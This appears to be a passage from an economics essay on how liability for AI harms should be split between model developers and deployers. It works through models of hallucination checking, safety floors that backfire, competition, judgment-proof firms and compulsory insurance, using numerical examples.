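An operator without liability may still check at the wrong times (Proposition 1). With d = 20, it checks when accuracy is between 0.10 and 0.83, while a liable operator checks when accuracy is between 0.25 and 0.96. Developer liability therefore causes too little checking when accuracy is high and too much when it is low. At low accuracy, the operator checks, and perhaps goes ahead, in cases where a liable operator would choose the safe act without checking.

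At a baseline of 0.5, however, the operator checks under either rule, and developer liability adds some investment. Joint profit is therefore higher under developer liability (0.97) than under operator liability (0.88), which reverses the result for d = 4. Operator liability is thus most useful when operators have little reputation at stake or when nobody traces their mistakes back to them.

According to Proposition 1, developer liability can also lead to too little risk-taking, because an operator that knows it won't check may avoid the AI altogether. This part appears to be wrong. For a given accuracy and price, removing the operator's liability can only make following the AI's advice cheaper. If checking and then acting was worthwhile for a liable operator, it is still worthwhile without liability. The paper's formulas allow an exception only if m is greater than 1, which would mean that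 checks caught more than 100% of hallucinations.

Better checking can reduce the developer's investment (Proposition 3), because a liable developer saves less by preventing a hallucination that the operator would probably have caught. With d = 20 and a baseline of 0.5, the developer would raise accuracy to 0.63 if checking were impossible, but raises it only to 0.53 when checks catch 80% of hallucinations. Joint profit is still higher with checking in this case, at 0.97 instead of 0.11. But replacing accuracy with checking can also lower joint profit, because the developer considers only its own damages and ignores the operator's cost of checking and the good opportunities lost when a check rejects a lucky guess.

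A stronger reputational motive can lower the developer's investment for the same reason. A better baseline can also reduce joint profit. With d = 20 and the developer liable, the operator stops checking once the baseline passes about 0.815. The developer then has to spend much more on accuracy, and joint profit drops from 2.06 to 2.03.

### Paying only if the operator checked

Conditional liability is meant to make both firms take care. The operator checks to escape liability, and the developer invests because it pays for the mistakes that checks miss. In the plotted case with a baseline of 0.5, joint profit is 1.19 if the operator can prove both that it checked and that it found nothing wrong.

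If the operator can prove only that it checked, it pays for a check to obtain the rule's legal protection and then follows the recommendation whatever the check found. Joint profit falls to 0.86, lower than under either simple rule.

| Rule, with a baseline of 0.5 and d = 4 | Accuracy | Does the operator check? | Chance of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liable | 0.50 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
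| Developer liable | 0.63 | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| Conditional, result provable | 0.53 | Yes | 1.4% | 1.19 |
| Conditional, only the check provable | 0.63 | Yes, but ignores the result | 5.5% | 0.86 |
| Operator pays 60%, developer 40% | 0.51 | Yes | 1.5% | 1.15 |
| Each pays half | 0.57 | No | 6.5% | 0.84 |

According to Proposition 4, once courts can verify that a check took place, operator liability can be the best of the three rules only under fairly narrow conditions. Checking must be worth its cost, baseline accuracy must be in the middle range, reputation must matter little, and the operator must be unable to prove what its check found. De Chiara and colleagues warn that the last condition may be common and that litigation over checks could be expensive. Software that automatically recorded each check and its result would help, provided the operator couldn't delete records of failures.

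Even when the conditional rule works, it encourages some checking that isn't worthwhile. In the plotted case, the operator keeps checking until accuracy reaches about 0.93, although stopping at 0.89 would be best. For low-risk tasks, an operator may check a recommendation purely to shift liability, even though it would go ahead whatever it found.

The two firms could also create a conditional rule by contract, much like Microsoft's copyright commitment. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit Microsoft to invest more in avoiding infringement, because it will have to pay if it doesn't. They leave these contracts out of their model, partly because checks may be hard to prove and partly because the law often prevents firms from limiting product liability by contract. The second reason seems weaker, since a ban that protects victims need not stop the two firms from dividing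 the damages between themselves.

### Splitting the damages

In a revised version of their paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) prove that giving the deployer a larger share of liability improves its decisions but never increases the developer's investment. The best split depends on whether the effect on the deployer's decisions or the effect on the developer's investment matters more.

In the plotted case, assigning 60% of the liability to the operator and 40% to the developer is slightly better than making the operator pay everything. An equal split is worse than making either firm pay everything, because the operator's share is too small to make it check the developer's safety work and the developer has only half the usual incentive to invest.

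The operator stops checking when its share of damages falls below about 57%. That figure depends on the invented numbers, but the change is sudden because the model treats checking as a yes-or-no choice. A small change in the operator's share can therefore have no effect or end checking entirely. A court that split damages equally because both firms seemed equally responsible could accidentally end the operator's checking and halve the developer's incentive to take care.

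### What a credible evaluation is worth

The central trade-off disappears if the operator can see how accurate the model is before buying it. Operator liability then leads to both the right investment and the right amount of checking (Remark 5). As in Hay and Spier's model, a liable buyer will pay more for safety that it can observe.

In the plotted case, the developer raises accuracy from 0.5 to 0.64. The operator still checks, the chance of harm falls to 1.1%, and joint profit rises from 1.12 to 1.33. A credible evaluation is therefore worth up to 0.21 per sale. In the model, the developer collects the whole gain, so it should be willing to pay for an independent audit that costs less than 0.21 per sale.

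Making accuracy visible to the operator is worth much less under developer liability. The developer would invest somewhat more, but the operator still wouldn't check, and joint profit would rise only from 0.99 to 1.03. So good public evaluations are more valuable when the law makes operators liable, and developers also have more reason to provide them.

To have this effect, an evaluation must reach customers before they buy, measure errors on tasks like theirs, and be difficult for the developer to manipulate. Court-ordered disclosure after an accident comes too late for customers who have already bought the model. Visible spending also complicates matters when the two firms choose their levels of care separately, because one firm's spending can change how the other behaves.

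### Competition and repeat customers

The model has one developer, which sells once and has no further dealings with the customer. Real developers compete, and customers can compare them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026. Open models, which developers publish for download, compete on the same index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that closed models held the top four places on 1 September and open models the next four.

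Competition alone doesn't solve the problem, because a rival's promise is just as hard to verify, but it does help with the qualities that public tests measure. An index like this one gives customers a good idea of a model's general ability, which in the paper's terms is mostly p₀. A hospital or law firm would still need to know how often the model invents facts in medical or legal work, which a general ranking doesn't measure.

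Repeat purchases probably give the developer a stronger reason to keep its promise. Suppose an operator discovers after one period that the developer broke its promise to raise accuracy to 0.64, and the operator never pays extra again. The developer saves 0.21 once but loses 0.21 of profit in every later period, so a reasonably patient developer would keep its promise.

Checking helps the operator learn how accurate the AI system is. At an accuracy of 0.5, checks would expose a third of favourable recommendations as hallucinations, compared with 23% at 0.64. A few hundred checks would usually be enough to tell the two apart. By making operators check, operator liability therefore also helps them learn which developers to trust, an advantage that an economic model with a single sale can't capture. However, this knowledge is useful only if the next version of the system resembles the last.

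Assuming full compensation makes operator liability look better. An operator that can't pay for all the harm behaves much like one that is liable for only part of it. In the plotted case, where it could owe damages of 20, it would stop checking if its assets were below about 11. The developer would still have no reason to invest, so neither firm would take care.

### What deployers can observe today

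The evidence suggests that deployers can learn far more about what a model can do than about the work done to make it safe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure, such as whether a company publishes risk evaluations or describes its training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the team added 55 new indicators and made several others stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

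Most of the companies did publish evaluations of their main models, but it is hard for a buyer to know how much to trust them. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This is a serious gap for an operator trying to estimate p, because a model trained on the test questions can score well on them without being accurate on new ones.

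Business customers may get better information. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on selling to businesses. This is consistent with developers disclosing more when buyers value disclosure, although Amazon also focuses on businesses and scored in the middle group. Large customers may also receive private information that a public index misses. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, so they are better evidence about companies' habits than about any model now on sale.

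The gap is wider for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all 30 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer could often find an evaluation of the underlying model. But that evaluation is weak evidence about the finished agent, which may have different instructions, tools and permissions. An integrator's customer therefore has to worry about safety work it cannot see at two firms, the integrator and the model's developer.

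Downloading a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained it either. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. But a deployer can test a downloaded model for as long as it likes, without the developer changing the model.

The best way for a deployer to catch common errors is probably to test the model on a sample of its own work, which is possible with most closed models too. Such a test would fairly quickly reveal that a model invents one legal citation in twenty. Rare failures are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 100,000, a deployer would need about 300,000 representative trials without a failure. Few deployers could afford that, but a developer or an independent auditor could run the trials once and publish the results for every customer.

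## How each firm responds to the other's safety spending

Even if each firm could see exactly what the other spends on safety, a legal duty on one could still lead the other to spend more or less, depending on how the two firms' safety measures work together.

Economists call two measures substitutes if taking one makes the other less useful, and complements if taking one makes the other more useful. The measures in the worked example are substitutes. The developer's measure halves expected harm, so it prevents 10 of expected harm if the deployer is careless, but only 5 if the deployer is careful, because there is less harm left to prevent.

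For an example of complements, suppose a developer can train its model to mark the answers most likely to be wrong, and a deployer can pay somebody to review answers. The marks prevent no harm if nobody reads them, but they help a reviewer catch many more errors. Say the chance of harm is 20% with neither measure or with the marks alone, 15% with review alone, and 5% with both.

| Expected harm prevented by the developer's measure | If the deployer is careless | If the deployer is careful |
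|---|---|---|
| Each measure halves the risk (substitutes) | 10 | 5 |
| Marked answers and human review (complements) | 0 | 10 |

The two firms' safety spending is substitutable when more spending by the deployer reduces the benefit of the developer's next euro (∂²p/∂x∂y > 0 in the accident model), and complementary when it increases that benefit (∂²p/∂x∂y < 0). In De Chiara and colleagues' model they are substitutes, since a liable developer invests less in accuracy when operators' checks improve.

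### A safety floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both firms. In their simplest model, the developer moves first and brings the technology to a safety level β₀. The deployer sees this and raises safety to β₁, the level of the finished product. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Their profits are:

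Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of each firm's safety work, and the squared terms make each further step cost more than the last. Nobody pays damages in this model, so the firms invest in safety only because it sells or because the regulator requires it.

Without a rule, the developer contributes δr/2c₀ to safety, and the deployer adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ regardless of how much the developer contributes. If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, so final safety is 0.50. Each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

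Now suppose the regulator requires deployers to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement lets the developer stop contributing. The deployer must still reach 0.49 to sell anything, and it stays in the market because it makes a tiny profit even when it provides all the safety itself. Final safety drops to 0.49. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but the developer saves the 0.0625 it was spending.

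Before the rule, the deployer added 0.25 whatever the developer did, so a developer that cut its contribution by 0.1 also cut final safety by 0.1 and lost revenue. With the floor, the deployer has to make up the difference, which makes the two firms' contributions perfect substitutes.

The next table gives the results for several floors, calculated from the paper's formulas with an equal revenue share.

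| Rule | Developer contributes | Deployer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 0.60 on the deployer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

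In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. The loss is trivial at 0.49 but grows as the floor gets lower, and just above 0.375 the product loses about a quarter of its safety. A floor above 0.50 raises safety, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit.

Theorem 3.1 extends the result to any positive costs and any split that gives both firms some revenue. There is always a floor that makes the final product less safe, slightly below the safety level the firms would reach by themselves. At such a floor, the developer gives up very little revenue by letting the deployer do the minimum, and saves a substantial part of its own costs. The range of harmful floors widens as the developer's share of revenue grows.

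In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares this to food safety. If the law held only restaurants to a standard, their suppliers could relax their quality controls, knowing every restaurant would have to inspect the food.

### When a weak floor can do harm

The firms might adjust their revenue shares when the rule changes. In the proof of their first example, Laufer and colleagues let the firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit once they know about the floor of 0.49. The developer's share rises to 88%. The deployer's share is then too small to pay for all the safety work, so the developer contributes 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety is still 0.49.

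That bargain isn't very plausible, because it leaves the deployer with no profit. But in a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and also tried two bargaining methods that give weight to both firms' profits. Weak floors lowered safety under every method.

The revised version also lets firms spend money on performance, and it shows that a safety floor can backfire only if firms would spend something on safety without it. If they would spend nothing, there is no safety spending for the floor to reduce.

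This limit matters most for harm to third parties. A hospital will presumably pay more for software that writes accurate clinical notes, so a weak rule on the software's integrator could lead the developer to spend less on safety. An employer may pay very little extra for hiring software that treats rejected applicants fairly, so there may be little voluntary spending to lose, and even a weak rule could help. American states have mostly regulated uses of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, so Laufer and colleagues' warning could apply to some of these rules and not to others.

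In the model, a floor on the developer alone never backfires, because the deployer moves last and can't leave the work to anyone else. But the model also assumes that a deployer can only add to the safety it receives, whereas in practice a deployer can weaken an AI model's safeguards by training it further, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that such changes can make rules on the original developer ineffective. That is a good reason not to put every duty on the developer, even if deployers can't exploit those duties the way developers can exploit a floor on deployers.

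### Floors on both firms

Minimum safety standards for both firms can raise safety and both firms' profits. In the example, the regulator requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.50 and the finished product to reach 1.00, so each firm contributes 0.50. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Both firms gain when both do more safety work, because each was doing less than would be best for the two together. A firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue that work produces. When both do more, each also receives half of the revenue from the other's extra work.

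Theorem 3.2 proves this for small increases at any split in which both firms receive some revenue. Raise the developer's floor to ε above what it would contribute voluntarily, and the floor for the finished product to 2ε above its voluntary level. Each firm then contributes ε more. The developer's profit changes by

δrε − c₀ε²

For a small enough ε, the squared term is much smaller than the other term, so the developer gains. The same calculation works for the deployer, using its own share and cost. In the example, ε is 0.25 and each firm gains 0.0625.

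The firms can't achieve this result through promises alone. Once the developer has contributed 0.50, the deployer earns more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it promised. The developer can foresee this, so it won't contribute 0.50. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest this could explain why some firms ask to be regulated.

A contract could achieve the same result if it specified each firm's safety work and a court could enforce it. This isn't possible in the model, where the firms can agree only on how to split revenue. For safety work that firms can measure, such as running an agreed set of tests, they might not need a regulator. However, they would choose the level of safety that maximises their own profits, which is too low if third parties bear some of the harm.

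### Competing deployers and a negotiated fee

Most developers have many customers, as in Tsoy's model of one developer and several competing deployers, such as rival travel agencies. After negotiating its fee, each deployer can add its own safety training to the developer's. Its effective amount of training is

N = k + n^ρ

where k is the amount of safety data the deployer collects and n is the developer's amount. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's data transfers to the deployers' tasks.

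Tsoy finds that each deployer has a target for N, the total amount of training data. At that target, one more data point would cost as much as it saves by preventing accidents. The deployer doesn't care who supplies the data, so it adds only enough to bring the developer's contribution up to the target.

Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half. If the developer uses 2,500 data points, they are worth 50, and each deployer adds the remaining 50. If the developer uses 3,600 points, they are worth 60, and each deployer cuts its contribution to 40. Total safety stays at 100 until the developer uses more than 10,000 points, when the deployers add nothing.

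The developer still has a reason to train, because training saves the deployers money and the developer recovers part of the saving through its fees. One round of training serves every deployer, so its value grows with the number of deployers. But the developer can train too little, because it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees and keeps only part of the saving.

The type of fee also affects how much the developer spends on safety. Under a subscription, a deployer pays a fixed sum on top of the cost of running the model. Under a token fee, it pays a markup on every token, the small unit of text by which developers measure use. The markup raises the cost of serving each customer, so the deployer loses sales to its rivals. If there are five deployers and their products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), the developer receives only about 71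 cents for every euro that the markup takes from a deployer's profit. Its reward for safety training falls in the same proportion. With ρ at one half and the deployers still doing some training, the developer collects about half as much safety data as it would under subscriptions.

Developers usually charge customers for running a model based on how much they use it, as Qian, Mehra and Liu note in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). Of the two ways of charging in Tsoy's model, this one is worse for safety.

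### What competition does

Competition between deployers raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer costly accidents can charge less and take customers from its rivals, and it ignores the rivals' losses when deciding how much to spend. With the same five deployers, and accident costs that halve whenever effective training doubles, each deployer's target is about 1.9 times the level that would be best for the industry.

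More competitors don't necessarily make every product safer. Each additional rival leaves a deployer with fewer sales and lower margins, so it gains less from reducing its accident costs. With the same numbers, each deployer's target is about 20% lower when there are five deployers than when there are two. Deployers could also spend more than is best for the industry's total profit and still spend too little to protect third parties, because that profit excludes harm the firms never pay for.

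Qian and colleagues model a market in which two competing deployers further train a developer's AI model to improve quality. Lower prices leave a deployer with less to gain from a better product, so it may invest less. They find that policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that strengthen competition on quality always help.

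In Tsoy's model, accidents cost the deployer money, so a firm competing on price has a reason to prevent them. In Qian and colleagues' model, better quality is profitable only if customers choose a product because of it. Liability for harm to third parties makes accidents costly to the liable firm even when customers don't care about safety. Price competition therefore seems less likely to undermine safety when deployers have to pay for accidents.

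Tsoy also considers competition among developers. If a deployer could switch to another developer or to an open model, it could negotiate a lower fee. Tsoy finds that the lower fee doesn't change safety investment, because it doesn't affect how much one more round of training would save. This holds only if the developer still earns enough to stay in business. If deployers actually switch to an open model that receives no further safety training from its developer, total safety is generally lower.

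### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy finds that a safety floor on either deployers or the developer doesn't reduce total safety. A floor on deployers changes nothing if it is below their target. If it is above their target, deployers train enough to meet it, and the developer trains at least as much as before. However, a very strict floor on either side could drive firms out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' stylised cost curve and to their model's lack of detailed competition and bargaining. Two more specific assumptions seem to explain most of the disagreement.

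One difference between the two models is what deployers do without a rule. In Tsoy's model, deployers already make up for any shortfall in the developer's training, up to their target, so a low legal minimum for safety gives the developer no new opportunity to leave work to them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer fills the gap only when the law requires it.

The papers also differ in when the firms agree on a price. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, they set the developer's share of revenue before it does any safety work, so a developer that does less shifts the cost to the deployer and keeps the same share. In Tsoy's paper, they negotiate the fee after the developer has finished its safety work. A deployer that has to do more safety work will pay less for the model, so the developer bears part of the cost it tried to avoid.

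The rule in the earlier example no longer backfires if the firms change how they set the price, even with one deployer and the same cost curves. Suppose they negotiate a fixed fee after the developer's work and split the remaining gain equally. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from its own improvements, so it adds 0.50 instead of 0.25, and final safety without a rule is 0.75. If the regulator then set a floor of 0.74 on the deployer, the developer would do better to keep contributing, because stopping would save it about 0.06 in costs but lose it about 0.15 of its fee.

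Real contracts can resemble either paper's assumptions. A developer that trains a model and then sets a price must consider how much extra work the model will need, which is closer to Tsoy's assumption. A long contract that fixes the price in advance and lets the developer replace the model later is closer to Laufer and colleagues'. The danger of backfiring is probably greatest under these long contracts, especially if the customer can't easily leave. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its predictions on real firms.

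### From safety floors to damages

Both papers mainly analyse safety floors, and their results don't necessarily apply to liability. A firm that has met a floor gains nothing from the regulator by going further, whereas under strict liability each further reduction in harm saves it money.

Because of this difference, liability avoids the backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose a rule making the deployer pay for harm to third parties replaces the floor, and each unit of safety prevents 0.2 of that harm. The deployer now gains 0.7 from each unit (0.5 in revenue and 0.2 in avoided damages), so it contributes 0.35 instead of 0.25. The developer still contributes 0.25, because it knows the deployer will add 0.35 whatever the developer does. Final safety rises from 0.50 to 0.60, provided the product remains profitable enough to sell.

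Under a negligence rule, a developer with no liability of its own can again leave safety work to the deployer. This can happen if a court considers only whether the deployer's finished product was safe enough, since a deployer that meets that standard owes nothing. A separate standard for each firm's own work avoids this, because a developer can't meet its standard by relying on the deployer.

Strict liability doesn't prevent every kind of free-riding. In the worked example, the developer's measure costs 4, the deployer's costs 2, and each halves the risk. Suppose the developer must pay three quarters of any damages, the deployer pays the rest, and they can't bargain over care. If the developer takes its measure, the deployer's measure would save the deployer only 1.25 in expected damages, so the deployer does nothing and the developer's expected total cost is 11.5. If the developer does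 nothing, the deployer's measure saves the deployer 2.5, so the deployer takes it. The developer then expects to pay only 7.5, so it is better off leaving the precautions to the deployer.

A developer that moves first will therefore leave the safety spending to the deployer, even though the developer bears most of the liability. The total cost to society is 12, compared with 14 if the developer were liable for everything and 11 if both firms took care. Moving a quarter of the liability to the deployer lowers the total cost here because the deployer's measure is cheaper. But if that measure were slightly less effective than the developer's, the same change would make harm more likely.

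Liability should be divided differently when the two firms' precautions are complements. Suppose marking doubtful answers costs the developer 4 and human review costs the deployer 2. If only the developer is liable, the deployer has no reason to review answers, so the marks are useless and the developer doesn't pay for them. Neither firm takes care, and the total cost is 20. If only the deployer is liable, it reviews the answers without marks, and the total is 17. If they split liability equally, both take care and the total falls to 11.

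*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a human supervisor who is liable for approving an AI agent's last step, while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not. If a better memory system would make the supervisor's review more effective, putting more pressure on the supervisor is a poor substitute for holding the designer liable.

A legally liable firm may still bear only part of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this case and finds that deployers do too little checking whenever they pay for less than the full damage their AI systems cause. They pay a smaller share when enforcement is weak, or when harm appears slowly or is spread across many people. One deployer's checking can also help others by producing better tools and shared knowledge about failures, but the deployer that paid for it receives only a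 small part of that benefit.

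## Firms that cannot pay for the harm

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such firms take too little care and take on too many risky projects. In his example, an electric utility worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because no accident can cost the utility more than $100 million.

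Many AI deployers are small enough that they might be unable to pay for the harm they cause. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because the providers are often early-stage companies with limited funds that could owe far more than their assets are worth.

### A deployer worth 15

Suppose only the deployer in the worked example is liable for the harm of 100, and it has assets of 15. Each firm's safety measure still halves the risk.

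If neither firm takes care, the deployer has a 20% chance of losing 15, an expected cost of 3. Its own safety measure costs 2 but would save it only 1.5. The developer's measure costs 4 and would also save the deployer at most 1.5, so the deployer won't pay for either. Neither firm takes care, and the total cost is 20, as it would be if nobody were liable. The deployer expects to pay 3 of that, and the third party bears the other 17. A project that brings in 4 will go ahead even though it costs society 20.

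With these numbers, a deployer takes its own safety measure only if its assets exceed 20, and it pays for the developer's as well only if they exceed 80.

Negligence does somewhat better here. If the deployer owes nothing once it has taken its measure, spending 2 saves it the full 3 instead of half of it, so it complies and the total falls to 12. Shavell proves that a negligence rule starts to produce proper care at a level of assets where strict liability still produces too little. However, he treats care as effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking reverses if care costs money. Care can be cheap for a nearly insolvent firm partly because money spent on precautions is no longer there for victims to collect. This effect is too small to matter in the worked example, where a deployer that spends 2 on care has 13 left to lose, so its expected cost under strict liability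 is 3.3 with care and 3 without.

### Making the developer pay the shortfall

Under residual liability, the deployer would still pay first, but the developer would owe the remaining 85. If neither firm takes care, the developer expects to pay 17. Its safety measure costs 4 and cuts that expected payment by 8.5, so the developer takes the measure and the total expected cost falls from 20 to 14.

The deployer still does nothing, because its measure would now save it only 0.75. But the measure would save the developer 4.25, so the developer has good reason to require it in the licence, in return for a discount of at least 1.25. If the developer can enforce that term, both firms take care and the total is 11.

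Hay and Spier prove a general version of this in their second proposition. When buyers can't pay for all the harm, and all have the same assets and the same tendency to cause harm, no other strict liability rule does better than residual liability. Write A for the deployer's assets. The deployer chooses its care, y, by looking only at the damages it can pay:

−(∂p/∂y)A = 1

Since A is less than H, the deployer takes too little care, and no division of strict liability can fully correct that. The developer's safety work is a different matter. As before, competition pushes the price of the model down to the developer's costs, which now include its expected share of the damages:

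x + p(x,y)(H − A)

The deployer pays this price, plus y for its own care and p(x,y)A in expected damages. The total is x + y + p(x,y)H, which is what society wants to minimise. Deployers therefore choose the developer whose safety work minimises this total, given how little care they take themselves. They also buy the right quantity, because the price includes the harm they can't pay for.

The next table shows why the deployer should pay first, even if it can't pay for all the harm. Like Hay and Spier's model, the table assumes that deployers can see how safe an AI model is and that the developer can't control how they use it.

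| Deployer's assets | Total cost, only deployer liable | Total cost, developer pays the shortfall | Total cost, only developer liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| 100 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

A deployer worth 50 stands to lose enough that it will take its own safety measure. Making the developer liable for all the harm would remove that incentive and bring no benefit.

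If deployers can't see the developer's safety work, residual liability helps mainly with the poorest deployers. A developer serving deployers worth 15 still takes the safety measure, because doing so saves it 8.5 in damages. A developer serving deployers worth 50 would save only 2.5, because those deployers are already careful and would pay half of any damages. It therefore skips the measure, and the total stays at 12.

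If a deployer has only 15 to pay toward a harm of 100, residual liability makes the developer pay the other 85. An indemnity from the deployer doesn't help the developer avoid this loss, because the deployer has no money left to reimburse it.

### Deployers that differ in risk

Hay and Spier's second proposition holds even if buyers value the product differently, but it assumes that all buyers are equally wealthy and cause the same amount of harm. Hay and Spier drop these assumptions one at a time in the rest of the paper.

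In one numerical example, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every hundred buyers, ninety-nine never harm anybody and value the product at $12.99. The other buyer causes $300 of harm, values the product at $310.01 and has no money to pay damages. Every sale is worthwhile because the buyer values the product at more than the production cost plus any harm, though for the harmful buyer the difference is only one cent.

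If only buyers are liable, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains $296.02 per hundred buyers. If the manufacturer must pay for the harm that buyers can't, it has to charge everyone $13, because the average harm is $3 and it can't tell safe buyers from dangerous ones. The 99 safe buyers leave because $13 is one cent more than they are willing to pay. Only the dangerous buyer remains, so the price rises to $310 and society gains one cent.

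Whether residual liability does better than buyer liability depends on which buyers stop buying first when the price rises. Under residual liability, a manufacturer charges for the harm its average buyer causes, but the price should reflect the harm caused by buyers who would stop buying if it rose slightly. If dangerous buyers are more sensitive to price, the price is too low, but residual liability still does better than buyer liability (Propositions 3 and 4). If safe buyers are more sensitive, the price is too high and residual liability may do worse. In that case, greater differences in harm between buyers make buyer liability more attractive (Proposition 5).

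This part of the model assumes that nobody can make the product safer, so it leaves out the main benefit of residual liability. It identifies a possible problem with prices but does not fully compare the two rules.

An AI developer might have thousands of small customers that use its model to write advertisements and a few that let agents move clients' money. If the few earn more from the model, a uniform price increase could drive away the advertising customers and keep these riskier ones. A developer that hosts its own model can partly avoid this by charging more for risky uses or refusing them.

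### Deployers that differ in wealth

Hay and Spier next consider a market in which some buyers can pay for all the harm and the others can pay nothing. If only buyers are liable, the solvent ones choose safe products and use them carefully, while the insolvent ones buy cheap, unsafe products, use too many of them and take too little care (Proposition 6).

Residual liability fixes the second problem if manufacturers can tell which buyers are solvent. Every buyer then gets a product with the right level of safety. A solvent buyer pays only what the product costs to make, while an insolvent buyer pays extra to cover the damages it will leave the manufacturer to pay (Lemma 7).

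If manufacturers can't tell which buyers are solvent, insolvent buyers will claim to be solvent to get the lower price. Manufacturers can prevent this only by making the solvent buyers' product cost as much, and in a competitive market they do so by adding safety. Suppose the right amount of safety spending is 4 and an insolvent buyer leaves expected harm of 10. Both products then cost 14, but the insolvent buyer's price includes 10 for future damages, while the solvent buyer's goes entirely to safety. Insolvent buyers have no use for the extra safety, so they don't switch, and solvent buyers get much more safety than is worth paying for (Proposition 8). Residual liability is therefore better than buyer liability only if the share of insolvent buyers is high enough (Proposition 9).

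This problem is probably milder among AI deployers than among the gun owners in Hay and Spier's discussion. A developer can check a start-up's solvency by asking for its accounts or an insurance certificate, and it hardly needs to check a large bank's. Residual liability costs the developer nothing when the deployer is clearly solvent. But a company's assets can change between signing a licence and facing a lawsuit, so the developer would have to repeat the check.

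Hay and Spier also ask where a chain of liability should end. The Oklahoma City bomber, who killed 168 people, used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck from different companies. An AI agent that causes serious harm may similarly depend on a model, a cloud provider and several outside tools. Each extra defendant adds legal costs, so residual liability is worthwhile only where deployers leave a large part of the harm unpaid.

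### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require the deployer to buy insurance. Firms with few assets rarely want full cover, because most of the premium pays for harm they would otherwise leave to the victim. In the worked example, even if both firms took care, the deployer with assets of 15 would pay a premium of 5 for full cover plus the cost of taking care, compared with 3 if it went uninsured and took no care.

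As with voluntary insurance, the effect on care depends on what the insurer can see. If the premium reflects both firms' care, the deployer minimises its costs by paying for both measures, at a total of 11. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who may cause harm of $1 million. Without insurance, cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves that person $100. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects care, it saves $500.

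If the insurer can't observe how careful a firm is, requiring insurance can weaken the firm's incentive to take care, because an uninsured firm would risk its own assets. Paying the premium also leaves the firm with less to lose. In the worked example, the premium of 20 is more than the deployer owns, so the deployer would have to close. Closing it is good for society if its project is worth 10 to society, but bad if the project is worth 25 and earns nothing until later.

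Shavell compares this with a rule that lets only firms with enough assets take part in the activity. Such a rule doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care, but it shuts out some firms whose work is worth more than the harm it causes. The best asset requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm, because a firm that owns nearly enough to pay for an accident already behaves almost as it should, and excluding it achieves little. In AI, a strict requirement would fall hardest on start-ups, including those offering legal help to people who can't afford a lawyer.

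### What bonds did to Texas oil producers

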